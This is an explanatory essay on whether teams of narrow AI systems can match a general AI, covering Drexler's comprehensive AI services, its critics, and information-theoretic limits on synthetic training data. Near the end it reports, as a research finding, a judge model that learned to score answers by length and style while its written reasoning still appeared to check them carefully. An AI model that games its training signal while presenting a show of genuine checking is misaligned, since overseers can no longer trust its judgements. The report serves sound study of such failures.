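# Whether composing narrow AI systems can substitute for general intelligence

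## The question, and the ways in which AI systems can be combined

A narrow AI system is built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing Go or predicting the structures of proteins. A general system handles many kinds of task, including kinds it was not specifically trained for. Composition means joining systems so that the output of one becomes the input, training data, practice environment or judge of another. Researchers disagree about how far a composition of narrow systems could do work that would otherwise require a general one. *Compositional Generative Modeling* (2024), a paper in favour of building from small models, argues that a simple component needs little computation and is easier to understand and monitor than one very large model.

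The disagreement is sharpest over problems where real tests are slow or expensive. Donald Hobson and Logan Zoellner argued about such a problem in 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *A Data limited future*, Hobson (2022) supposed that deep learning can learn to do anything with enough data, and that the data would be the hard part. AI would then master tasks that many people do every day and that can be recorded, as well as tasks that a machine can attempt blindly a million times. It could learn to make an omelette, given many robots, a large supply of eggs and people to clean up after the first attempts, but it could not learn to make breakthroughs in AI research, because there have been too few to learn from. Hobson thought this situation could plausibly last for more than a decade.

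Zoellner doubted it, partly because of self-play, in which a system generates unlimited data by playing against itself. Hobson granted that self-play explains why AI can be so good at Go, but named three achievements he thought were beyond the next neural networks: advances in fundamental physics, the design of a fusion reactor, and breakthroughs in AI research. Zoellner asked why self-play would not cover these too, since "Physics, software and fusion reactors can all be simulated." A learning system could try out reactor designs in a simulation much as a Go program tries out moves, without first needing data from many past reactors. Hobson answered that such a system would look for designs that break the simulation. A shorter reply in the LessWrong copy of the thread, *I strongly doubt we live in a data-limited AGI timeline*, said that self-play does give limitless data, but only for things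 that one can efficiently simulate or practise on.

Zoellner's reply extends naturally to a team of AI systems, although he did not propose one. The simulator and the designer can be separate systems, and either can be a trained model. The same idea has since appeared in arguments about AI research. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' expectation that AI systems will generate the data and learning environments used to train the next generation. Forethought, whose newsletter has examined the same bottleneck, thinks it plausible that a data shortage will hold back the automation of AI research.

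### Narrow, general, and what "substitute" could mean

Published definitions of general AI differ in how much they demand. The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines narrow AI as a system focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem, and general AI as one that addresses a broad range of tasks with satisfactory performance. A note to the second definition adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform every task a human can. A chatbot that translates, summarises and writes code passably might meet the main definition but would not meet the stronger one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that the term often serves as shorthand for highly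 capable systems of various kinds.

It is more useful to treat narrow and general as the two ends of a scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose one with a zero point and five levels:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Master one specific task, such as a single game, without transfer even to closely related domains |
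| 2 | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Operate across domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Operate across the majority of human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Fulfil the entire suite of human cognitive tasks |

They place AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at level 1 and a Waymo self-driving car at level 2. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control at level 3, but rate Claude higher on autonomy and on the complexity of the goals it can pursue. These ratings are two authors' judgements, not measurements, but they show that a system with tools can act more independently and take on harder goals without moving up a level in generality.

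In *Software²*, an essay in The Gradient on systems that produce their own training data, Jiang (2023) defines generality by comparing models rather than by fixed levels. Model A is more general than model B in a domain D if A performs at least as well as B on every task in D and better on at least one. Two models cannot be ranked if each outperforms the other on some task in D.

A combination C can substitute for a general system G over a domain D if P_C(t) ≥ P_G(t) for every task t in D. Whether it can depends on the size of D, and people tend to confuse three different sizes.

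D may contain a single valuable problem, such as producing one reactor design that works. Engineers can then choose the components and tune the connections by hand for that problem, and it does not matter if the result is useless for anything else. D may instead cover a whole field, such as fusion engineering. That would include the behaviour of the hot fuel, the magnets and the wall materials, as well as less well-defined work such as finding out why a machine failed or deciding which experiment to run next. Producing one good design does not show that a combination can do the rest of this work.

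Or D may cover all fields, up to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 5. This demand is different because nobody can list the tasks in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite a taxonomy by Morris and colleagues that includes learning new skills among the abilities of a general system. A collection of specialists would need this ability too. If none of its members could do a task, it would need a way to produce the missing specialist without a person building it.

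Hobson and Zoellner were partly arguing about different sizes of D. Zoellner's reply concerns particular problems, each with its own simulation, while Hobson's forecast covers everything for which data are scarce. If someone used a simulator and a narrow design program to produce a working reactor, Hobson would have to remove one item from his list, but most of his forecast could still hold.

### Four ways of combining systems

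Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, define a compound AI system as one that tackles tasks using multiple interacting components, which can include several calls to models, document retrievers or external tools. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) divides the components into models, which predict or generate; ordinary algorithms, which route requests and enforce constraints; and tools, such as databases and code execution. Compound systems combine their components while running, but developers can also combine systems during training. The four arrangements below include both approaches.

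**One system generates training data for another.** Synthetic data come from a program or model rather than from measurement or people. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a small language model to use tools, but practice tasks with checkable answers were scarce. They had a language model invent a database for a chosen subject area and tools for working on it. The model then wrote plausible user requests and, for each one, the sequence of tool calls that would satisfy it. Another model made the requests harder by adding constraints. They trained the small model on the resulting thousands of tasks, which covered ten subject areas. In distillation, a closely related method, developers train one model directly on another's outputs.

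**One system serves as another's simulator.** The learner proposes an action, the simulator predicts the result, the learner adjusts, and the cycle repeats. Jiang's example is an assistant that learns to schedule meetings and order groceries through a web browser. It could do much of its practice in a model of web pages, which its developers would update from the assistant's experience on the real web. Researchers call a learned simulator a world model. A simulator can also be a conventional program that calculates from known equations, and the learner may be unable to distinguish the two. The newsletter Thoughts in Between describes how DeepMind trained a controller for the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device, extensively in simulation.

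**One system judges or filters what another produces.** Google's AlphaCode 2, as Zaharia and colleagues describe it, uses language models to write up to a million candidate programs for a single coding problem. Other components then run, group and score the candidates, and the system discards nearly all of them. In a hypothetical example from the same article, the best model solves 30% of contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. Drawing many samples from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. The gain depends on good answers being easier to recognise than to write. This is often true of programs, because a computer can run them, but a reactor design can't be tested so easily.

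**An orchestrator calls several systems as tools.** The orchestrator, often a language model, splits up a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The orchestrator picks an intermediate goal, breaks it into subtasks and notes which depend on others. It assigns each subtask to a system based on that system's abilities, cost and tools, and runs independent subtasks in parallel. It then combines the results and either starts another round or gives a final answer. For a question that needs a current price and a calculation, for instance, it might use a search engine to find the price and a model trained for mathematics to do the calculation.

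Claims about narrow systems most easily go wrong in their treatment of the orchestrator. The tools in *ToolOrchestra* include specialist coding and mathematics models, but also GPT-5, a general language model from OpenAI, which also judged whether answers were correct during training. Good performance from such a system is weak evidence of what narrow systems can do without a general one among them. People can also be a hidden source of generality, because whoever chooses the structure for joining the models has to understand the problem well enough to divide it up. *Compositional Generative Modeling* concedes that current work of its kind assumes a structure fixed beforehand, and that this limits how well the combined system copes with situations unlike those it was designed for.

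### Why costly tests matter

Games are the easy case for machine learning because a computer can play a game of Go in little time, the rules determine who won, and losing does no harm. Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* lists games among the areas where rewards are easy to obtain and come quickly, and cites AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess through self-play with no human training data.

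Hobson's figure of a million rounds is much harder to reach when the trials are physical. A million trials take less than twelve days at one a second, but about 2,700 years at one a day. Fusion experiments are much closer to the slower rate. Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) recount the history of the Joint European Torus in Oxfordshire, where scientists and engineers worked on a single experimental machine for 40 years until the project ended in 2023. A learning method that needs a million attempts cannot get them from such a machine. Greater intelligence would not entirely remove this difficulty. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI points out that a million fast AI systems might design a rocket far sooner than a human team could, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI has limited room to speed up those steps.

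Researchers can run the trials in simulation instead, but an accurate simulation can require a great deal of computation. Hobson gives the example of quantum field theory, the theory of elementary particles, which physicists can more or less simulate for one proton using a huge amount of computation. Researchers therefore take an interest in surrogate models, which they make by gathering the results of a limited number of real tests or accurate simulations and training a model to predict the result from the design. They can then use the model to predict results for untried designs, and if each prediction takes a fraction of a second, a million trials become feasible again.

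A surrogate gives a prediction for any design, even one unlike all its training examples (an out-of-distribution design). Such a prediction may be badly wrong, and the output may not reveal the error. The only way to find out is to check the prediction against the ground truth, meaning the actual answer as established by measurement, proof or some other authoritative source. ISO/IEC uses the term more loosely, for the value attached to an item of labelled data, and warns that this value may not correspond to the real world. The difference matters when one model labels data for another, because a mistaken prediction used as a training label is ground truth in the ISO/IEC sense even though it is false.

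An external check is a source of correction that the learning system does not determine, such as a proof checker or a laboratory test. It is not always obvious whether a combination has one. When Su and colleagues trained on their invented databases, a program carried out the reference tool calls and compared the resulting database with the one the learner's calls had produced. The comparison involved no opinion, and the learner could not influence it. But a language model had written both the database and the reference calls, so the program could show only that the learner had acted correctly in an invented world. The researchers also discarded tasks whose reference calls caused an error, tasks that needed no action, and tasks that language models failed to solve in eight attempts. The last rule removes broken tasks, but it also removes sound tasks that were too hard for the models vetting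 them, and it cannot separate the two.

A surrogate model reduces the resources each trial takes, and the other way to reduce the total is to learn from fewer trials. Sample efficiency measures how few examples or trials a system needs to learn something. Hobson's robots would use a wholesale supply of eggs to learn to make an omelette, while a person needs a handful. Hobson thought data efficiency was the one advantage humans would keep over machines. If a general system shared that advantage, it might succeed with fewer real tests than a narrow learner and its surrogate would need.

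## Drexler's proposal of comprehensive AI services, and the replies to it

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that many AI services, each doing a limited task, could together do whatever a general system could do. He called such a collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The ability to produce specialist services that the collection lacks is central to his account of advanced AI.

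Drexler argued against a common picture in which researchers build a single AI agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. Much of his report explains why services would be safer than such an agent. A critic can accept that services would be safer but deny that they could do the same work, or the reverse.

### Services, and the service of making new ones

Drexler defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A typical service delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. His favourite example is translation, where the task ends once the system has returned the text in another language. Complex services call on simpler ones, as a self-driving car relies on separate functions for perception, planning and guidance.

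Many of Drexler's services would perform narrow tasks but use very broad knowledge. He points out that a translation system could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and he thinks it could have more knowledge about the world than any person while doing nothing except translating. Such a system is very different from a Go program, and engineers might adapt it to other tasks fairly easily.

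Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can take on new tasks because developing a service is itself a service. If a hospital wants a program that plans nurses' shifts and none exists, one system interprets the request and asks about anything unclear, and another proposes a design. Others build the program, add it to the collection, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report on LessWrong in a post with the same title, adds that the development service might train a new model or simply connect existing services.

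Drexler equates general intelligence with the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. In his view, no single task requires every competence, so no one product needs them all. The generality lies in the development process as a whole, which several systems can share.

He supports this with an argument about AI research. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, and the remaining work of AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate that work too. The conclusion follows, but the first premise already contains most of what a sceptic would dispute. Drexler could cite programs from 2017 that searched for better neural network designs, but in 2019 people were still doing a large part of the work of developing AI services. He acknowledged that people still had to define what those programs searched through, and he expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations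 to depend on human insight for some time.

Drexler answers the objection that a collection of finished tools cannot learn as a person does. He argues that learning and competence come together in people but not in software. A brilliant engineer who lost the ability to form long-term memories would still be brilliant, and developers routinely release AI systems that no longer learn. Developers can pool the experience of many copies, train an improved version centrally and send it to all of them. A fleet of cars could learn this way from millions of miles of driving a day, although no individual car learns on the road.

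Drexler saw little practical reason to build a general agent in addition to AI services. He argued that any technology capable of producing a self-improving agent could first speed up ordinary AI development, and that developers can test, replace and compare separate components more easily than the hidden parts of a single system. But he drew no sharp line between services and general agents. He accepted that advanced services would make a general agent easier to build, and thought somebody would probably build one unless others actively prevented it.

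Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked about a service that would forecast how disruptive a new technology will be. Such a service would have few past cases to train on, and their lessons may not carry over to new technologies and social conditions. A narrow system could easily miss what was new. A general reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he could not really explain how to build the forecasting service. He took Drexler's proposal mainly as an extrapolation from the way AI had progressed.

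Dai's example raises Hobson's data problem again, this time in development, because the service that makes services needs data or trials for each new specialist it produces. In the same exchange, Shah suggested that developers in a world of services might cope without human-level explicit reasoning by using good simulators, collecting data from many copies of a system, or trying many designs and keeping the best. These substitutes are plausible for web search or driving, but much weaker for a fusion reactor because there is no fleet of reactors to collect data from.

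### How finely tasks divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months, was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system superhuman at nearly everything. For instance, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as they do. But he doubted that services would remain competitive with a unified system, because many complex tasks do not divide into parts that separate systems can handle.

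His example was the essay he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept revising the impression as he wrote. He could not see how to split the work of understanding an idea among several services, or how one service that did all the understanding would pass the result to another that did the writing.

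Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, a general system's parts and their connections, though he did not deny that such a system might have parts. His reason was that nobody knows the best internal structure, and training usually finds a better one than people would design. He noted that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the proposal would exclude nothing.

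Drexler replies in the report that systems trained on seemingly indivisible tasks learn to divide the labour internally, and that specialisation has robust advantages wherever a system must learn many different skills. This is evidence that good solutions have structure, but it does not show that designers can find that structure beforehand, or train the parts separately and then join them, as composing narrow systems requires.

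Shah drew a similar lesson from the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on the whole task at once (end to end) had overtaken systems that engineers built from separately designed stages. He expected services to arrive first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computation. But he thought a unified agent would outperform services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

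The economist Robin Hanson took Drexler's side in *How Lumpy AI Services?* and compared the dispute to an old one about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few enormous firms. Most scholars today do not expect this even without regulation, and economists have studied in detail why a company makes some things itself and buys others. A company tends to make what needs close coordination with its central decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest from smaller suppliers, which tend to be more efficient. Hanson accused the critics of ignoring this history, and also that of programmers overestimating how easily they could build large software without internal structure.

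His comparison gives engineers a usable test. A narrow system can design a reactor's magnets if somebody can specify in advance the field they must produce and the space they can occupy. If each plasma experiment changes those requirements, and the magnets' limits change which experiments are worth running, then designing the magnets is hard to separate from planning the experiments. The comparison is less reliable as a forecast. Companies stay small partly because people have limited attention and lose information when they hand work to one another, and AI systems may not have the same limits.

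Ngo's second argument for a unified system starts from the observation that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services also needed similar faculties, sharing them would be more efficient than building them again for each service, and having one system that picked up new tasks quickly without retraining would be more efficient still. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

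Ngo also thought that efficiency would favour removing people from the process. If a chief executive cannot improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends, or on the way another carries it out, a company gains by letting the systems act directly. Drexler disagrees about strategic decisions, because he thinks quality matters more than speed there and people can choose among options that AI systems suggest. Even if people stayed involved, something would still have to combine the services for unfamiliar tasks. Ngo expected this overseer to need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long, complex plans. He guessed that Drexler would propose building the overseer from bounded services too, which would again raise the question of how well such a task can be divided.

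In a later post on the EA Forum, Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that developers who split AI into separate services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", which would make the services irrelevant, or end up with enough general intelligence in one of them to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. Soares was replying to an imagined version of Drexler, whom he called "Imaginary Eric", and he warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

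Soares used "irrelevant" to mean that people with narrow AI could not use it to end the danger from general AI before somebody else built general AI. Services could transform drug discovery and still be irrelevant in this sense. On the other side of the dilemma, Drexler would not be troubled by a very intelligent service, since he never required services to be weak. He held that a system can apply any level of intelligence to a bounded task without acquiring goals beyond it.

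That reply addresses safety but weakens the case for substitution, because a collection that relies on one member's broad understanding still uses a general system, only on a bounded task. Drexler's central claim is that nobody needs a general *agent*, and it leaves open how many of the services would have to be general *models*.

### Foundation models, and newer versions of the idea

Developments since 2019 have made this gap more important. Drexler's report does not discuss foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This method makes generality cheaper when there are enough tasks. Suppose that training one specialist costs $10 million, training a foundation model costs $1 billion, and adapting it to each task costs $100,000. For a thousand tasks, the specialists would cost $10 billion and the foundation model $1.1 billion. In general, the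 foundation model is cheaper when the number of tasks exceeds F/(c − a), where F is the cost of training it, c is the cost of each specialist and a is the cost of each adaptation. In this example, the threshold is about 101 tasks.

Companies still have reason to make specialized models under this arrangement, because a large general model is expensive to run. A company that translates millions of documents, for example, could save money by making a smaller model that only translates. But the smaller model now gets most of its competence from the general one, and may also inherit its mistakes. Drexler counted on diverse, independent systems to check one another's work, but two services adapted from the same foundation model may miss the same error.

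A commenter on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, judged ChatGPT-4 more unified than a reader of Drexler would have expected, because all its copies share the same memories and receive the same upgrades. But Drexler had predicted central training and shared upgrades. The greater difficulty for his picture is that one model came to handle so many of the tasks he had expected separate services to perform. His framework can accommodate a foundation model as a component that the development service uses to make other systems, but it then provides less support for the idea that general capability need not be in any one system.

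*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, returns to part of Drexler's position. It proposes a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general capability may appear first in coordinated groups of agents that each fall short of AGI and have skills the others lack. Shah, who expected unified systems to win later, could accept this hypothesis because it concerns what might come first. The agents also need not be narrow, since an agent built on a language model already handles many kinds of task.

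*AI Must Embrace Specialization* (February 2026) makes the stronger claim that generality is the wrong target. It argues that humans are not truly general either, and that AI should aim for superhuman performance in specialised fields. Yet its proposed goal is a system that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important they do, which is closer to Drexler's service for developing services than to a fixed set of narrow tools. The hard question is still how such a system would learn in fields where it can run only a few trials.

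### Proving a theorem and designing a nanomachine

The success of some narrow systems does not show how far such systems can go, because the remaining problems may be of a different kind. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a written exchange in 2021. Ngo pointed out that people had expected chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding to require much more general systems than the ones that eventually succeeded at them. He expected this pattern to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research.

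Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, before AI became powerful enough to destroy the world. He did not expect an AI to be able to design nanomachinery for factories made by proteins before that point. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem" and added that only the nanomachinery could decisively change the world's situation.

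He does not explain in his comment what separates the two problems. One relevant difference is how a solution can be checked. A proof checker is enough for a theorem, but a nanomachine has to work among real molecules, including under conditions that its designer did not think to simulate. That makes the design harder to check, but it does not show that the task requires general intelligence. A narrow system with an accurate simulator that takes little compute might design a working nanomachine even if a general system with no way to test its designs could not.

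Ngo did not reply to that comment directly, but his earlier argument amounts to an answer. He sees a continuous range between memorising patterns and general intelligence. To memorise more and more patterns from the real world, a system has to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others, so it gradually builds a model of the world. On this view, a system could progress from theorems to molecules without crossing a sharp boundary.

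Ngo illustrated this with chimpanzees. Their brains are very similar to human brains, and in his view humans diverged from them too recently for a major change in the underlying mental processes to be likely. He attributed most of the human advantage to bigger brains, small adaptations for learning from others, and a rich culture to learn from. He then imagined a species with only a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed that this species would be superhuman at scientific research. If he is right, science requires much less generality than it seems to, provided the system has the right training. He admitted that the thought experiment was strange and might not add much to existing intuitions.

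Yudkowsky accepted that memorising more patterns requires more abstraction. But he denied that this shows that systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could eventually match the depth of human understanding, or reach it from as few examples as humans need.

Although Ngo was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about narrow systems, he expected rich artificial training environments to be hard to build and long-term feedback from the real world to be slow. Yudkowsky thought environments would not hold AI back much, since posing a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving one. He is probably right about puzzles and games. But an environment for designing nanomachines has to be accurate as well as difficult, or Hobson's objection to simulated reactors applies.

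### A worked example: specialists, teams and a general AI

Most of this debate proceeds by analogy, which makes it hard to tell how large an advantage specialisation gives or when that advantage runs out. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) turns the comparison with firms into a mathematical model. The model separates competence, or skill at the work itself, from coordination, which determines how productivity changes as a team grows.

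Their example has two tasks, coding and writing. A coder has skills (9, 1), meaning 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has (1, 9). If x and y are a team's average skills at the two tasks, its competence L is their harmonic mean:

L = 2 / (1/x + 1/y)

For a coder alone this gives 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and a writer alone gets the same. A team with equal numbers of both has average skills of (5, 5), so its competence is 5. Competence nearly triples without anyone improving, because the harmonic mean depends mostly on the weaker skill and each specialist makes up for the other's weakness. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. Hiring more coders does not produce it, and neither does adding copies of one AI model, since they all have the same weak points.

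The gain depends on both skills being needed. If the score were an ordinary average instead of a harmonic mean, a coder alone would score 5 and gain nothing from working with a writer.

Larger teams can divide work more finely, but their members also spend more effort keeping track of one another. For a team of m workers with average coordination k, the model gives

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(k−1)

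The exponential term represents the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly at first, then levels off. When k is below 1, the last term falls as the team grows. Output per worker is highest at m = 1.75/(1−k) − 1. Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best team size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. The model also includes coordinators, who have skills of only (1, 1) but a coordination score of 0.97.

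| Team | Competence | Output per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coder | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 6 coders | 1.8 | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| 3 coders and 3 writers | 5 | 13.8 | 82.7 |
| 6 coders and 6 writers | 5 | 13.2 | 158.9 |
| 3 coders, 3 writers and 1 coordinator | 4.4 | 13.0 | 91.0 |

In the example, twelve specialists produce more as two teams of six (165.3 in total) than as one team of twelve. A coordinator is the least capable worker when judged alone, so adding one lowers a team's average competence. But it improves coordination enough to raise the team's total output, and the best team size increases to seven.

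In this model, a general AI can beat a mixed team of specialists even if it is worse than each of them at their own task. Suppose the AI is equally skilled at both tasks and a copy costs as much to run as a person costs to employ. If it coordinates as well as the specialists do, it matches the mixed team once its skill reaches 5, although the coder and the writer each have a 9. With a coordination score of 0.85 it needs a skill of about 4, and with 0.96 about 2.9. Imas and colleagues run one such case with the AI's skills fixed at 4. As its coordination rises past about 0.85, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than firms made up only of people, and the number of specialists employed drops at once from twelve to zero.

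Above a coordination score of 1, output per copy keeps rising with the size of the team, and a single giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output. Imas and colleagues believe current AI is well short of that score and cite measured failures of teams of language models. Even when an AI is better than everyone at both tasks, some specialists keep working in a smaller market that the AI firms leave to them, provided they can accept much lower pay. In the main example, their wage falls from 4.15 to 0.39.

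This result comes from a model and is not evidence about real AI systems. Imas and colleagues say its scenarios are not forecasts, and they call the formula for output a little ad hoc. The result also depends on the rule that a team's skill at a task is the average of its members' skills. Suppose instead that each worker has a fixed amount of time, so that coders only code, writers only write, and the generalist divides its time between the two. The mixed team then produces 4.5 units of each kind of work per member, and a generalist needs a skill of 9 to match it. The more realistic rule depends on the work, because a person who understands both halves of a design may contribute more than the hours they spend on each would suggest.

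The specialists in the example are also people, while its AI is a single general type that firms can copy. The competence calculation would also allow both specialists to be narrow AI systems, which could be copied as easily as the general one. Giving them the same coordination score is harder to justify, because a human coder can ask the writer what a sentence means or point out that the plan makes no sense, while a program that predicts protein structures only returns a structure. A team of such programs would depend heavily on its coordinator, and the coordinators now available are people and general language models.

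## What one system can learn from another, and what it cannot

Information theory limits how far one AI system's output can replace real measurements in teaching another. This limit applies to both narrow and general systems.

### The data processing inequality

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) uses a standard theorem to work out when synthetic data can improve a model. Let X stand for the facts about the world that matter for a task, D for the data that developers have collected, and Z for the model they train. The mutual information I(X;D), measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose one of eight alloys is the strongest, and each is equally likely to be. The uncertainty is 3 bits, since three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the strongest alloy. A test that rules out four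 alloys provides 1 bit.

Assume that the model has no access to X except through D, which gives the chain X → D → Z. There are two ways to split up the information that D and Z together provide about X:

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D)

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The term I(X;Z|D) is what the model could add for somebody who already had the data. It is zero, because everything the model has learned about X came from D. Setting the two lines equal then gives I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|Z), and since the last term cannot be negative,

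I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

By the data processing inequality, a model trained on the alloy test can have at most 1 bit of information about which alloy is strongest, however large the model and however long the training. The random numbers used in training do not help, because they have nothing to do with alloys. The same limit applies to a model that writes the training data for its successor. If no outside information enters the loop, each generation has at most as much information about X as the one before it.

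Developers can raise the limit by adding an external signal S, such as a laboratory result. The model then learns from D and S together, and the bound becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D,S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The new term measures only the information S adds to the data. Another alloy test that rules out the same four alloys adds nothing, while one that rules out two of the remaining four adds 1 bit.

S can also come from another AI system if that system was trained on different measurements, which gives a way to judge a composition. A model trained only on D cannot contribute S, even if its design is completely different. Two such models could write training data for each other indefinitely without gaining any information about the alloys that was not already in D.

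Li and colleagues saw a closed loop go wrong while training a language model to judge whether a chatbot's replies met requirements such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and it learned in each round from its own earlier judgements. It accepted fewer replies every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies stayed the same. The drift was hard to notice because the judge's criticisms looked reasonable in any single round. The researchers give no figures for this case, and the inequality does not explain why the judge became stricter instead of more lenient. It does imply that nothing inside the loop could supply the missing information about what users wanted.

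A model can learn the wrong thing from an external signal. The same researchers trained another judge to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic. They accidentally took all the correct examples from one family of models and all the incorrect ones from another, which wrote shorter, terser answers. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced set stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful checking. Accuracy began to rise again once the researchers balanced the sources.

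Random errors did much less damage. Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 replies 16 times each, and only 24% of the replies got the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times. A model trained with this judge still improved, including on unfamiliar tasks. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while a consistent bias adds up, so a noisy judge may be a better component than a consistent but biased one.

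### What a limited learner gains from computation

AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, yet by the inequality's measure it gained no information from them, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this puzzle to classical information theory's assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. Such a receiver could work out perfect play from the rules and would learn nothing from watching games. Real learners have limited computing power, so they benefit from having the consequences of the rules worked out for them.

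They propose a measure called epiplexity for what such a learner can gain. Take all the programs that can predict a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data after using the program's predictions. The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, which measures the patterns that the learner can capture. The remaining bits measure what looks random to that learner. A more powerful learner may find patterns in data that looks random to a weaker one.

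Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits can specify any such rule. The researchers updated rows of 64 cells 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting one. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models quickly learned everything they could. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because they could not distinguish the result from randomness. Under rule 54 they learned a lot of structure and kept improving with more computation. The three datasets took the same amount of computation to produce, so the choice of what to simulate can matter more than the quantity of data.

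The order of the data also affected what models learned from records of chess games. When the final position came before the moves instead of after them, the models had to work out the moves from the position, which is harder. They made more prediction errors but learned more structure from the same games.

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that one system can usefully train on another's simulations because running a simulation can turn hidden structure into a form that a limited learner can use. It adds that a surrogate model may lose only fine details that the next system could not have used.

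Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract from data, and Finzi and colleagues warn that this structure may be irrelevant to a particular task. The structure may also misrepresent the real world. The rules of chess define the game completely, so working out their consequences can only help. But the equations behind a reactor simulation may omit something, such as an impurity in the wall material. Millions of simulated runs can teach a designer what those equations imply, but they can't reveal the impurity, because it didn't affect the data.

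### Learning from several specialists

A model can also become better than every system that taught it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define transcendence as scoring higher on a test than the best of the model's sources. To find out when this happens, they invented facts about fictional people, places and things, which no language model could have seen. They simulated experts who knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about others, generated many short paragraphs from the experts' beliefs, and trained small language models on the text.

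When every expert writes about every topic, a model trained on their writing can average out their mistakes. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, yet a model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 give mostly different wrong ones, so the correct answer is the most common. This works only if the model gives its most likely answer. When it chose answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as an individual expert.

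The mistakes also have to be independent. If 30 of the 100 experts shared the same false belief, the model would learn it. This seriously restricts teams of specialists adapted from one foundation model.

A model can still do better than experts with shared misconceptions if they write mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

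Here r_a(x) is how well expert a answers question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a training example about x came from a. Experts who write more about a question must therefore tend to answer it better. With enough experts who kept to their subjects, the trained model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

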